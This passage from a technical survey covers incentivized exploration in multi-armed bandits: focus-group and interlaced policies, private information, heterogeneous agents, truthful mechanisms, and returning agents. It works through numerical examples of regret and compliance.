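Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 of the two-person groups described above. If the actions succeed 50% and 60% of the time, the better action looks better in nearly every cluster, so the aggregators take it and lose nothing. If the success rates are 50% and 50.5%, the worse action looks better in about 42% of clusters. The aggregators for those clusters take the worse action and the others take the better one, which produces large samples of both. The policy therefore explores most when the success rates are close, which is also when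 taking the worse action lowers the chance of success least.

The proof considers four ranges for the gap Δ between the two average rewards:

- **Large:** every cluster identifies the better action, and only members of focus groups lose anything.
- **Medium:** some clusters mislead their aggregators, but the clusters' combined data identify the better action for everyone later.
- **Small:** even the combined data from the focus groups are inconclusive. In at least one cluster, however, action 1 does better than its true average and action 2 does worse, and in another the reverse happens. The aggregators therefore take both actions many times, and their results settle the question.
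- **Negligible:** nobody can tell the actions apart, but choosing the wrong one costs little.

Ignoring logarithms, each cluster has T^(4/7) focus groups and T^(6/7) aggregators, sizes that balance three losses. The focus groups lose about T^(4/7) in total. A cluster can mislead its aggregators only if the gap is below about 1/√(T^(4/7)) = T^(−2/7), so T^(6/7) aggregators lose at most about T^(4/7). The aggregators' results can leave only gaps of about T^(−3/7) unresolved, so T people lose about another T^(4/7). The regret is at most a constant times T^(4/7) · log T.

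### Interlaced levels

More levels let people distinguish smaller gaps. With L levels, the regret grows as T to the power 2^(L−1)/(2^L − 1), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows this leading term for a million people.

| Levels | Exponent of T | Leading term for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
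| limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

About log log T levels are enough for regret of √T, up to logarithmic factors. This matches a known result for algorithms that can revise their plans only a few times, such as those for staged clinical trials. Each level after the first in Immorlica and colleagues' policy acts as one such revision. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) reports that about log log T stages are enough for regret close to √T with two actions, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends this to any number of actions.

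The obvious way to add levels is a tree in which each group draws on a separate set of groups one level down. Exploration depends on chance differences between groups, and separate sources keep those differences independent. But if each group needs σ sources, a tree with L levels needs σ^(L−1) groups at the bottom, and all of them choose with very little information.

Immorlica and colleagues instead use σ² groups at every level, each labeled with two numbers, u and v, between 1 and σ. Group (u, v) sees the results of all the groups in the level below whose first number is v, along with everything from the levels below that. Groups with the same v therefore see the same recent data, which divides each level into σ families. An action gets explored if just one family's recent data happens to favor it. All the families share the older data, but each level is so much larger than the last that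 the older data cannot outweigh the chance differences in the newest.

Some gaps are too small for the next level to resolve reliably but too large to guarantee that it will try both actions. The policy therefore gives each group above the first level a larger companion group that sees the same data. It hides the companion group's results from the next level, so that they do not affect exploration there, but shows them to all later levels.

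A second version uses more levels, about log T / log log T, and also does well when one action is clearly better. Its regret is at most the smaller of 1/Δ and √T, up to logarithmic factors, although the policy does not use Δ. The number of past results that person t sees is at least t divided by a power of log T. In both versions, the algorithm can run the levels on only a small fraction of people and show everyone else the full record.

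### What the guarantees cover at a million people

For a million people, the logarithmic factors alone make the regret expression larger with three levels than with two. With natural logarithms, the two-level expression, T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3), is about 24,000, while the three-level expression, T^(4/7) · log T, is about 37,000. Without the logarithms, the leading terms suggest that a third level would cut regret from 10,000 to about 2,700. With them, the three-level expression is smaller only above about two billion people.

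The constants matter far more. The three-level theorem specifies 2¹⁰ · log T clusters, where T is the number of people, which is about 14,100 clusters for a million people. Each cluster has about 1,840 focus groups and 21,300 aggregators, so the policy would need 26 million focus groups and 300 million aggregators to serve one million people. The policy fits only when T exceeds about 4 × 10²⁴, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any realistic number of people.

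Some of the constant may be unnecessary. The proof's estimate implies that about 215 clusters would make it nearly certain that each action gets lucky in at least one cluster. The rest of the constant ensures that the combined clusters can detect any gap too large for luck to hide. But even 215 clusters would need 4.6 million aggregators at the stated size, so the policy would need different proportions as well as fewer clusters.

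The interlaced policy is further from practical use. Its proof requires the groups at each intermediate level to be at least σ⁴ times as large as those one level down. With σ at 14,100, that factor is about 4 × 10¹⁶.

The two-level policy does fit, since with two actions and an N_est of 1 it puts 48,000 of the million people into pairs. The constants in its proof still give a useless regret bound of about 480,000, when taking the worse action every time would lose at most 333,000. However, the policy is simple enough to analyse directly. For people who use plain averages, as in the example with pairs, the worst case is a large gap, where the focus groups lose about 10,700 and almost nobody loses anything afterwards. When the gap is small, mistakes after the focus groups add only about 1,000 to the regret. Splitting early users into isolated groups therefore looks workable when initial beliefs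 are weak, but the case for the extra levels is still purely asymptotic.

### Shared results and late reviews

The focus groups must not all see the same early results. Suppose the first two people are celebrities, so everyone hears how they fared, and each tries a different action. If the actions succeed 50% and 60% of the time, the worse one succeeds and the better one fails with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. People who rely on plain averages then never try the better action again, as under full disclosure, however many groups there are. Immorlica and colleagues prove a similar result for longer runs of early outcomes that everyone sees.

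Delayed reviews can also stop a group from exploring. Suppose everyone initially prefers action 1, which succeeds half the time, and estimates action 2 at 0.4. If reviews appear immediately, the second person switches with probability 0.5, because one failure lowers action 1's average to 0. If 100 people choose before any reviews appear, they all take action 1, and the probability that its average falls below 0.4 is only about 0.02. The extra data make the group's estimate more accurate but reduce the chance variation that leads people to explore.

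The algorithm can reduce this risk by assigning people to groups in rotation. With 24,000 pairs, a group's second member would arrive 24,000 people after the first, which leaves plenty of time for a review to appear.

Under the two-level policy, families and friends can share their results with little harm as long as their circles are small and separate. The first N people can be connected in any way, provided their network contains M focus groups of the required length. The people whose results a group can see, including its own members, must number at most twice that length and must not overlap with those of another group. The regret is then about N + T/√M, up to constants and logarithms, where T is the total number of people. For example, if there are 10,000 suitable groups among the first 40,000 of a million people, this comes to 50,000.

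In the three-level policy, each aggregator can also see some focus-group members from outside their cluster, and these can be the same people for every aggregator. The number allowed is about the square root of the number of focus groups per cluster, or 43 at the theorem's stated size for a million people. A cluster's total number of successes randomly varies by about the same amount, so the extra results cannot cancel out that variation.

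These results apply to particular networks, and there is no general theory for other networks. Banihashem and colleagues (2026) call learning from a partly visible history an important open question, even when each person chooses only once. Chakarov and colleagues consider a harder kind of leak, in which people learn about the past from sources hidden from the algorithm. A later section covers that case.

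Two people may also notice that the algorithm shows them different ratings for the same restaurant. Immorlica and colleagues expect large differences to become rare as the records grow, and suggest putting family members in the same group. The algorithm can restart the policy whenever a new restaurant opens, which multiplies the regret by about the square root of the number of restaurants.

### A simulation of the focus groups

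Immorlica and colleagues also simulated focus groups with two actions. They measured how often a group takes its less popular action, compared with an algorithm in full control that splits its trials equally. The price of incentives is half the group's size divided by the expected number of times it takes the less popular action. A price of 1 means that nothing is lost. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its discussion treats larger values as worse.)

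In the simulation, action 1 is better, people always estimate it as high as the model allows and action 2 as low as it allows, and ties go to action 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this is the worst case within a broad class. They varied the group size, N_est, the permitted bias and the gap between the actions (0.05 or 0.1), and ran the simulation up to 100,000 times for each setting.

The strength of initial beliefs, N_est, mattered most. The loss in performance was acceptable when N_est was small but rose quickly as N_est increased. The best group sizes were fairly small, and nearby sizes did almost as well.

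The probability that people switch to action 2 depends heavily on N_est. Suppose the gap is 0.1, action 1 succeeds 55% of the time, and there is no bias once people have N_est results. People then switch only after N_est results for action 1 with an average below 1/3. If N_est is 1, the second person switches after a single failure, which has probability 0.45. If N_est is 20, the 21st person switches only if at least 14 of the first 20 trials fail, which has a probability of about 0.02.

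The two-level policy's regret bound grows only as the cube root of the price, provided that the algorithm has a rough estimate of the price and adjusts the number of groups. Multiplying the price by eight therefore doubles the bound. Very strong beliefs would still make the policy impractical, just as they make exploration through recommendations exponentially slow.

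## When people know or believe things the algorithm does not

The recommendation policies described so far work because the algorithm can predict how each person will respond to a message. It knows the person's prior, and it knows that the person has learned nothing about earlier rounds from anyone else. In practice, a driver may have heard a traffic report on the radio, and a diner may have a friend who tried the new restaurant last week. People may also start from different beliefs, or want different things. (A returning person's own memory is another source of private information, which the next section covers.)

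### Seeing the record by chance

Chakarov and colleagues extend the running example so that, from the second round on, each person has a one-half chance of having seen the complete record of past actions and rewards. If the algorithm knows who has seen it, it tells those people to take the action they would choose anyway, leaves their rounds out of its plan, and persuades everyone else as before.

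Problems arise when the algorithm can't tell who is informed. Suppose action 1 has yielded a reward of 0.6. An informed person will refuse to take action 2, which they expect to yield 0.4. Chakarov and colleagues count advice as incentive-compatible only if a person would follow it whatever they may have seen. By that standard, the algorithm can never recommend an untested action 2 once action 1's reward, r, exceeds 0.4. The loss is therefore 0.072 per round, the same as under full disclosure, even though half of the people have seen nothing.

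The solution is to let informed people refuse recommendations, rather than require everyone to obey. The algorithm follows its usual threshold policy, but if someone rejects a recommendation to test action 2, it makes the same recommendation to the next person, and so on until someone accepts. Half of the people are uninformed, so this takes two attempts on average. Chakarov and colleagues allow the algorithm to send any kind of message, but this policy only recommends actions.

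Uninformed people still need a reason to accept, and earlier refusals weaken that reason. Chakarov and colleagues' proof checks each stage of the plan separately and concludes that the advice is good at every stage. This overlooks what a repeat implies. The algorithm repeats a recommendation only after an informed person has refused it, which happens only if r is above 0.4, so anyone who knew they were hearing a repeat would refuse as well. However, they don't know, and the average over all the cases still favours compliance. When an uninformed third person hears "take action 2", there are three possibilities:

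- Somebody has tested action 2 and it paid 1. This contributes an expected gain of 0.16.
- The second person was informed and refused, so r is between 0.4 and 0.8. This has a probability of 0.2 and costs 0.2 on average, an expected loss of 0.04.
- r is above 0.8 and it is the third person's turn to test. This has a probability of 0.2 and costs 0.5 on average, an expected loss of 0.1.

The third person complies because the gain of 0.16 slightly exceeds the total loss of 0.14, and later people have more reason to comply. Total regret is 0.58, compared with 0.508 when nobody sees the record. If more than about 64% of people were informed, the third person would refuse, and the algorithm would need different thresholds. If everyone is informed, the situation is equivalent to full disclosure, and no policy can help.

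### Choosing any action that is not dominated

Private information also undermines people's own calculations. To interpret a recommendation, a person must work out what earlier people probably did. If those people acted on signals the person knows nothing about, or broke ties in unknown ways, the person cannot assign probabilities to the possible histories and so cannot apply Bayes' rule.

Chakarov and colleagues therefore make a weaker assumption, that people avoid dominated actions but may otherwise choose as they like. An action is dominated if some other action has at least as high an expected reward in every scenario consistent with what the person knows, and a higher one in at least one of those scenarios. A scenario combines a prior from a known list with a reasonable way earlier people could have behaved.

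The table compares this free choice with two kinds of obedience. Under weak obedience, people follow any recommendation that isn't dominated. Under strict obedience, they are certain to follow a recommendation only when it is the only undominated action. "Yes" means that some policy makes regret grow more slowly than linearly.

| Example | Weak obedience | Strict obedience | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
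| Action 1 always pays 0.5, action 2 is uniform between 0 and 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Running example, half of the people see the record | no | no | yes |
| Running example, everyone sees the record | no | no | no |
| Two actions with a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of paying 1, and nobody knows which is which | yes | no | yes |
| Three actions and two possible priors (described below) | yes | no | no |

Each row describes a single example, so the table shows what can happen but does not establish what usually happens. Chakarov and colleagues leave open which kinds of private information allow exploration in general.

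The first row is the tie from the section on fixed rewards, where nobody ever tries action 2 if everyone settles ties in favour of action 1. Doubt about how other people settle ties can break this deadlock. If the first person took action 2, the algorithm sends the second person the reward from that action. If the first person took action 1, it sends a random number between 0.5 and 1. Someone who receives a number above 0.5 cannot tell whether it is a real reward or a random number. Either action 2 is better or the two actions are tied, so action 1 is dominated. This works only if the second person thinks the first may have chosen action 2. If everyone knew that ties always go to action 1, the second person would be indifferent again.

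In the last row, action 1 has reward 0 and action 2 has reward 0.5 under one prior, and the other prior swaps them. Under both priors, action 3 has reward 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. Obedient people would test action 3 and, if its reward were 0.25, then test action 1, which would reveal which prior is right. People who choose freely may take action 3 forever, because each alternative has reward 0 under one of the priors and so neither dominates it. The algorithm then never learns which prior is right and cannot tell them, and the loss averages 0.125 per round.

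### Small differences that people ignore

People often don't bother to switch for a tiny improvement, such as a route that saves one minute. Chakarov and colleagues model this by letting people take any action unless another beats it by more than a margin ε. Even a small ε can stop exploration entirely.

Suppose action 1 pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ε is 0.1. Action 2 pays 0.45 or 0.525 with equal probability, so its average is 0.4875. People who avoid every dominated action start with action 1, which averages 0.5. The algorithm reveals the result, and if it was 0, the second person tries action 2. After that, everyone can take the better action.

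With the margin, the first person may take action 2, because action 1 is better by only 0.0125. Suppose action 2 pays 0.45. Action 1 now looks better by 0.05, which is still within the margin, so everyone may go on taking action 2. The algorithm has learned nothing that could persuade them to switch. Action 1 would have paid 1 half of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.26 per round.

The same tolerance helps the algorithm if people instead use it to follow any recommendation that loses them less than ε. They are then easier to persuade than strict maximisers. Approximate guarantees of compliance, including the one that follows, assume this kind of tolerance.

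### Conflicting priors and an uncertain place in the queue

Ramalingam and colleagues drop the assumption of a shared prior. Each person has their own beliefs about the rewards, which may be wrong or contradict other people's, and the algorithm has no access to them. The method instead requires people to be unsure how many others came before them. For example, they may know the time of day, but not whether they are customer 113,495 or customer 113,900.

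The result rests on swap regret, a standard measure of how well a bandit algorithm performs. Ordinary regret compares the algorithm with a single action taken in every round. Swap regret compares it with every rule that replaces each recommended action with another, such as "whenever the algorithm picks action 2, take action 1 instead". Let I(t) be the action recommended in round t and u(t, a) the reward that action a would have paid. For a person who gives probability D(t) to being in place t, the weighted swap regret is

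max over rules φ of Σ D(t) · [ u(t, φ(I(t))) − u(t, I(t)) ].

Suppose a person believes they are equally likely to be in any of 1,000 rounds. The algorithm recommends action 2 in 400 of them, where action 1 would have given an average reward 0.05 higher, and recommends action 1 in the other 600, where it is the better choice. The best swap rule only replaces action 2 with action 1. This raises the average reward over all rounds by 0.4 × 0.05, so the swap regret is 0.02. If told to take action 2, the person could expect to gain 0.05 by taking action 1 instead, which is the swap regret divided by the probability of getting that recommendation (0.02 / 0.4).

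Zero swap regret therefore means that, averaged over the places a person might occupy, nobody can gain by disobeying any recommendation. This is the definition of incentive compatibility, with the average over places added. Real algorithms have some swap regret, so the guarantee is approximate. Leaving out noise and changing rewards, the argument runs as follows, where R is the weighted swap regret:

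1. A person told to take action a expects to gain from switching to b by E[ μ(b) − μ(a); told a ] / P(told a). The numerator is at most R.
2. The denominator cannot be very small if a might be the best action. Suppose a leads every other action by at least Δ. Every round in which the algorithm recommends something else then costs at least Δ, so it can do so in at most a fraction R/Δ of rounds.
3. If the person gives this case a probability of at least α, then P(told a) is at least α(1 − R/Δ).
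4. The expected gain from disobeying is therefore at most R / (α(1 − R/Δ)).

If R is 0.01, α is 0.1 and Δ is 0.2, the limit is about 0.105. Rarely recommended actions are the weak point, because a small total regret could be concentrated in the few rounds where the algorithm recommends them.

The algorithm does not need to know anybody's prior, because some bandit algorithms have low regret for every possible sequence of rewards, and hence under every belief about rewards. Instead, the conditions apply to what people believe:

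- Each person thinks that every action has at least probability α of beating all the others by Δ or more, on average over the places they might occupy.
- They think average rewards change slowly from round to round. The true rewards may change in any way.
- They expect everyone else to follow the recommendations. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore describe compliance as an approximate equilibrium.
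- They are sufficiently unsure of their place.

If people believe that rewards barely change, ordinary regret is enough, because one action is then best in nearly every round and no swapping rule can do much better. The algorithm must still keep regret low on every stretch of rounds that a person might think they are in. Ramalingam and colleagues use an existing algorithm, Exp4.S, which has regret of at most about √(TK log(TK)) on any stretch. If someone thinks they are equally likely to be anywhere in a window of L rounds, the bound is √(TK log(TK))/L per round. This shrinks towards zero only if the window is longer than about √T times a logarithmic factor.

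Ramalingam and colleagues suggest that being unsure by about 500 places either way is enough, but this is a statement about growth rates. With a million people, two actions and the unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound for any stretch is about 5,400. Averaged over a window of 1,000 places, that is more than 5 per round, which is useless when rewards cannot exceed 1. With a window of 100,000 places, unchanging rewards, and α and Δ as above, the full theorem allows a gain of up to 0.95 from disobeying. The limit falls to 0.09 for someone with no idea of their place among the million. Tuning the algorithm to windows of 100,000 lowers the limit for those windows to about 0.30, but gives up the guarantee of low regret over the whole run.

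Being very unsure of one's place in the sequence also helps when rewards change. A person who thinks all million places are equally likely can imagine being randomly assigned to one of ten blocks of 100,000 places, then to a place within that block. If disobeying gains little in each block, it gains little overall. So people only need to believe that rewards are nearly constant within each block, not over all million rounds.

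### Neighbours who see each other's choices

Ramalingam and colleagues assume that people see only their own recommendation. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Economic Recommendation Systems*, study what happens when people also see which actions some of their predecessors took, but not the rewards. For example, commuters may notice whether a neighbour drives or takes the train without knowing how long the journey takes.

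Bahar and colleagues point out that the threshold policy can fail even if people see only their immediate predecessor's action. In the running example, the third person follows a recommendation to take action 2 because the second person may already have found that its reward is 1. But if the third person saw the second take action 1, they know that r is above 0.8 and that they are being asked to test action 2. They expect 0.9 from action 1 and 0.4 from action 2, so they refuse.

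Their alternative makes each test depend only on r, and not on what earlier testers found. The algorithm names a few testers in advance. It tells all of them to take action 2 if r is below action 2's mean reward, and otherwise tells only the one whose slice of values contains r. It chooses the slices so that r averages no more than action 2's mean reward over all the cases in which a given tester receives this advice. In the running example, this works out as follows:

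| Tester | Hears "take action 2" when r is |
|---|---|
| Person 2 | below 0.8 |
| Person 3 | below 0.4, or between 0.8 and about 0.966 |
| Person 4 | below 0.4, or above about 0.966 |

This version needs three testers instead of the threshold policy's two. It is wasteful when r is low, because persons 3 and 4 must take action 2 even if person 2 has found that it yields nothing. But testers no longer have to hope that somebody else has already done the test to be willing to comply. Bahar and colleagues present this version for people who observe nobody else, then adapt it to social networks.

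For N people, their main theorem allows at most N^β people to have more than N^α neighbours, where

2α + β < 1.

Under this condition, there is an incentive-compatible policy for which the share of people taking the worse action approaches zero as the population grows. If nobody is exceptionally well connected, β can be zero, and everyone may have up to nearly √N neighbours, or about 1,000 in a population of a million. If α is 0.3 in the same population, most people may have up to 63 neighbours, and fewer than about 250 people may have more. The theorem does not guarantee a result for any particular population size.

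Persuasion fails when everyone sees all earlier choices. In the running example, suppose nobody has yet taken action 2. Each new person knows this, so the algorithm cannot persuade them to test it by leaving open the possibility that an earlier test succeeded. As a result, r can average at most 0.4 across all the cases in which a test ever happens. At best, the algorithm can have action 2 tested whenever r is below 0.8, which leaves it untested forever with probability 0.2. The resulting loss is permanent, at 0.008 per round, a ninth of the loss under full disclosure.

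Bahar and colleagues call their condition tight because this fully connected network lies on its boundary, with α = 0 and β = 1. Some denser networks may still permit exploration, since one failure on the boundary doesn't mean that every network beyond it fails.

Their opening example has a different problem. A train journey takes between one and three hours and a drive between zero and six, with every duration equally likely. The drive is faster a third of the time, but it takes three hours on average, which is the longest the train can take. So by the condition for fixed rewards, no recommendation will persuade anyone to be the first to drive, with or without neighbours.

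### People who want different things

So far, people given the same evidence have agreed on which action is best. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) lets rewards depend on a person's type, such as vegan or meat-eater. The aim is then to learn the best action for each type. Some types may refuse some actions under every policy, so the benchmark is the best action that any algorithm could get each type to take.

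One of their examples shows why it matters whether the algorithm knows people's types. Half of the diners in a town are vegans and half are meat-eaters, and they choose between two restaurants. In state A, both restaurants suit meat-eaters better, and in state B, both suit vegans better. The two states are equally likely, and the rewards (on a scale from 0 to 4) are:

| Diner | Restaurant 1, state A | Restaurant 2, state A | Restaurant 1, state B | Restaurant 2, state B |
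|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-eater | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Vegan | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

At first, both types expect 2.5 from restaurant 1 and 2 from restaurant 2, so the first diner goes to restaurant 1. If the algorithm knows that this diner is a meat-eater, a reward of 3 reveals state A. It can then send later meat-eaters to restaurant 2 and vegans to restaurant 1, which raises the average reward from 2.5 to 3. If it doesn't know the diner's type, a reward of 3 could equally well have come from a meat-eater in state A or a vegan in state B. Collecting more anonymous rewards doesn't help it identify the state, so everyone keeps going to restaurant 1.

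A survey after the meal would solve the problem, because diners who have already eaten have no reason to lie. The algorithm still doesn't know the next diner's type when giving advice, but it can send a menu, a message that names an action for each type, such as "meat-eaters should try restaurant 2, and vegans restaurant 1". Immorlica and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns types afterwards can explore everything it could have explored if it had known them in advance, though it may take much longer. Chakarov and colleagues' repeated recommendation also amounts to a menu, but it sorts people by what they have seen instead of what they like.

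Whether diversity helps also depends on whether the algorithm learns people's types. If it does, adding a new type can only increase what it can explore. The newcomers may willingly take an action that others avoid, and the algorithm may then be able to use their results to persuade the others to try it. When types stay hidden, diversity can do harm. If everyone in the town were a meat-eater, the first reward would reveal the state, but adding vegans makes the rewards uninformative.

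This example works only if the types are exactly balanced. If 60% of diners were meat-eaters, 60% of the rewards would be 3 in state A and 40% would be 3 in state B, so a few hundred anonymous rewards would reveal the state with near certainty. For hidden types in general, Immorlica and colleagues give a policy whose average reward approaches that of the best menu it could get people to follow. People must accept a small expected loss, because the algorithm can only estimate which types produced its data.

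### Getting people to report their type

People choosing from a menu have no reason to misstate their type, but they can have one when they must report it first and the system then acts on the report. *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025) studies this case, with clinical trials as an example. A patient reports a medical profile, and the hospital picks the treatment by a lottery whose odds depend on the profile. The patient has seen the trial's results so far and the odds for every profile, so they may invent an allergy to avoid a treatment that looks inferior.

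Thompson Sampling gives patients a motive to lie about their profiles. Suppose treatment 1 looks best for two profiles, but the evidence is stronger for the first. The algorithm might give treatment 1 to 90% of patients with the first profile but only 60% of those with the second, because it still has more to learn about them. Patients with the second profile can then raise their chance of getting treatment 1 by claiming the first. Hu and Duan prove that, in the worst case, the algorithm settles on an inferior treatment for one of the profiles and regret grows in proportion to T. Simple methods that ignore the reported profile when exploring give patients no reason to lie, but their regret grows as T^(2/3).

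Their method adjusts the lotteries in each round by solving a linear program. It keeps the odds as close as possible to those of Thompson Sampling under two main constraints: no patient may prefer the lottery given to another profile, and the overall share of patients receiving each treatment must stay the same. A solution always exists, because the system can give the same averaged lottery to all patients who would otherwise envy one another. If the two profiles above are equally common, everyone can receive treatment 1 with probability 0.75.

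Hu and Duan prove that with two profiles and normally distributed priors and noise, regret grows only as log T for any fixed set of treatment effects. In simulations with six treatments, three or five profiles and 2,000 patients, regret also grew more slowly than the number of patients. Regret was higher than under Thompson Sampling with honest patients, and the gap widened with more profiles because patients had more lotteries to envy.

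The patients in this model cannot refuse the treatment they are given, so Hu and Duan solve a different problem from that of persuading people to follow recommendations. A doctor who can only advise would have to satisfy the constraints of both problems.

### When diversity makes full disclosure work

If people differ enough, the algorithm may not need to hide anything. Suppose everyone in the running example sees the full record, but each person also has a taste for action 2 that adds between −0.7 and 0.7 to its reward, with all values equally likely. After action 1 has given a reward of r, a person tries action 2 if 0.4 plus their taste exceeds r. Even if r is 1, one person in 14 likes action 2 enough to try it. Someone therefore tries it soon, and that person loses nothing, because they prefer that action.

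With tastes between −0.3 and 0.3, nobody tries action 2 when r is above 0.7, which happens 30% of the time, and people are then stuck as before. Tastes must vary enough to outweigh the strongest evidence the record could contain against an action. When rewards are noisy, one person trying an action despite its record is not enough either. Each action needs a steady stream of people who prefer it whatever the record shows, so that later results can make up for early bad luck.

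The results must also be useful to people with other tastes. In this example, anyone who knows the tester's taste can subtract it from the reported reward and learn what reward action 2 would give them. But in the town of vegans and meat-eaters, an unsigned review is useless because readers can't tell which group its author belongs to. This is why the positive theorems usually assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of observable features, with the same unknown weights for everyone who takes that action. If the features of those who take it vary in every direction, their results determine all the weights, and hence the action's reward for everyone else.

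Ramalingam and colleagues cite three papers, by Bastani, Kannan, Raghavan and their colleagues, that prove good regret bounds for algorithms that never deliberately explore, provided that people differ enough. Those differences must include some people favouring the neglected action. Diners in a town may have widely varied tastes and still never learn that the restaurant that looks least promising is excellent, if it is nobody's first choice.

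## A new person each round or the same person returning

People who return remember earlier rounds themselves, unlike the informed drivers and watchful neighbours of the previous section, who learned about them from somebody else. Most of the guarantees so far avoid this complication by assuming that a new person arrives each round, chooses once and leaves.

In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) study an algorithm that cuts a long list of options to a few, from which a person picks, as when a doctor chooses among suggested diagnoses. Comparing their model with bandit models in which people make the final choice, they remark that those models have a new person at every step, and that this makes selective disclosure possible. They make the remark in passing and do not prove it.

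A new arrival has no memory of earlier rounds. In the running example, the algorithm has a record of action 1's reward that the second person lacks, and all of the algorithm's influence comes from that difference. A new arrival also gains nothing from later rounds, so they have no reason to refuse advice now in the hope of better advice later.

People who come only once also can't check the algorithm's record against their own experience, so they have to trust it. Under the threshold policy, the algorithm tells the second person to take action 1 only if its reward is above 0.8. Someone who was second in many such problems, with fresh rewards each time, could tell that the algorithm had broken this policy if they followed a recommendation to take action 1 and got a lower reward even once.

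A public record can partly replace a receiver's own experience with the sender. Best and Quigley's *Persuasion for the long run* considers a sender whose credibility comes only from a record of past accuracy, which a sequence of short-run receivers can consult. If all the feedback is public, keeping the sender honest often requires wasteful punishments. The sender can achieve the results of Bayesian persuasion without them if the record gives only coarse summary statistics.

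### One memory, two memories or many

Suppose one short-sighted person makes every choice and remembers the rewards. The algorithm's record then contains only this person's own actions and rewards. Any message can depend only on that record and on random draws unrelated to the rewards, so it cannot change the person's estimates. They choose the action that looks best on the full record, as they would under full disclosure. This is true for any prior and for random or fixed rewards.

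In the running example, action 1 pays a fixed r, uniform between 0 and 1, and action 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Assume that people settle ties in favour of the recommended action and do not talk to each other. The chance that somebody eventually tries action 2 then depends on who makes the choices:

- **One person who returns.** As under full disclosure, they try action 2 only if r is at most 0.4, so the probability is 0.4.
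- **Two people, A and B, who alternate.** A learns r in round 1. B does not know it, so the threshold policy works on B as before, and B tests action 2 whenever r is at most 0.8. If r is higher, B takes action 1 and learns r too. In round 3, A knows that r is above 0.8 and that B has therefore not tested action 2, so A refuses to test it. B refuses in round 4 for the same reason. The probability is 0.8.
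- **A new person each round.** Unlike A, the third person knows neither r nor what happened in round 2. As the earlier calculation showed, they therefore agree to test action 2 in all the remaining cases, and the probability is 1.

| Who chooses | Chance that somebody ever tries action 2 | Permanent loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| One person who returns | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| Two who alternate, threshold policy | 0.8 | 0.008 |
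| A new person each round | 1 | 0 |

Three people taking turns would be enough to get the result in the last row, because the testing ends before any of them returns. But if A and B compared notes after every round, they would share one memory, and the probability would drop to 0.4.

The figure of 0.8 is for the threshold policy, which tests as early as possible. A policy that randomises can do better with two people. Suppose r is 0.5 and the algorithm asks B to test action 2 with probability one-third. A hears "take action 2" in round 3 in two cases. In the first, which has probability 0.133, B has found that action 2 pays 1, and A gains 0.5 by taking it. In the second, which has probability 0.667, A is the tester and loses 0.1 on average. The expected gain and loss are both 0.067, so A complies. Action 2 is then certain to be tested, and the algorithm can save most of B's willingness to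 test for higher values of r.

This has a limit. For a given r above 0.4, let q be the probability that B tests in round 2 and P the probability that anyone ever does. All later testers know r, and the only thing that can persuade them is the chance that the other person has already had a success. Hence

(P − q)(r − 0.4) ≤ 0.4 · P · (1 − r).

P reaches 1 only if B's expected loss at that r, q(r − 0.4), is at least 1.4r − 0.8. Over all values of r above 0.4, B accepts a total loss of 0.08, equal to B's gain from switching when r is below 0.4. If the algorithm covers the lowest values first, this total is enough for r up to about 0.91. Two people who return can therefore bring the probability close to 0.91, though it may take many rounds, and no policy can bring it to 1.

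Donahue and colleagues' remark is therefore slightly too strong. The algorithm needs enough separate memories, and new people are the simplest way to get them. The same is true of the focus groups described earlier when rewards are random. The second member of a pair sees the first member's result, so one short-sighted person who chooses twice behaves just like a pair. A thousand people choosing twice each would give later arrivals the same data as a thousand pairs.

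### People who look ahead

A returning person may also be patient, and then the algorithm may not need to persuade them to explore. In the running example, a person who makes two choices and cares about the total expects 0.5 and then 0.58 if they start with action 1, since they will switch if r is below 0.4. If they start with action 2, they expect 0.4 and then 0.7, because they will keep action 2 if it pays 1 and otherwise move to action 1. Starting with action 2 gives an expected total of 1.10, compared with 1.08 for action 1, so they try action 2 first.

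With no limit on the number of choices, even fairly impatient people do this. Suppose each round matters δ times as much to a person as the one before. Comparing the two actions' Gittins indices shows that the person starts with action 2 if δ is above 5/9 (about 0.56). A less patient person starts with action 1 and then tries action 2 if r is below 0.4/(1 − 0.6δ). This cut-off is 0.57 when δ is 0.5, compared with 0.4 when δ is 0.

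When rewards are random, each person needs more choices, because a few trials provide little evidence. Banihashem and colleagues showed that under full disclosure, regret still grows in proportion to time for any fixed number of choices per person.

Another problem with several patient people is that each would like someone else to do the testing. Suppose two people each make two choices, at the same moments, and each sees everything the other does and receives. If one tests action 2 in the first round, the tester expects 1.10 in total, while the other, who takes action 1 and learns about action 2 from the tester, expects 1.20. If neither tests, both expect 1.08. Economists call such situations strategic experimentation. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) identify this free-riding as the main difference between the strategic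 experimentation literature and their own model, in which each person chooses once.

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* that people's patience can still save an algorithm effort. Their model uses payments instead of selective disclosure. Many people choose among the same K actions over a long period, but each action's average reward differs from person to person. The algorithm receives all the results, and its task is to identify the action that is best on average across everyone, as a company might when deciding which product to make.

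The algorithm only observes for the first half of the time, when people who want a good total reward must explore on their own. If a person's best action succeeds 60% of the time, the known lower limit for trying an action that succeeds 50% of the time is about 49 · log T trials in the long run, where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that comes to roughly 450 trials per person, which the algorithm doesn't pay for. In the second half, it pays only for evidence that is still missing, and with enough people the payments fall almost to zero.

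A patient person, unlike a short-sighted one, might turn down a bonus to make the algorithm offer more later. Shi and colleagues prevent this by setting the bonus at 1, the largest possible difference between two rewards, and never offering another to anyone who refuses.

### People who forget

A returning person who remembers nothing can be treated here as a new person. The threshold policy would get them to test action 2 within three rounds with certainty, provided they still know the policy and the round number.

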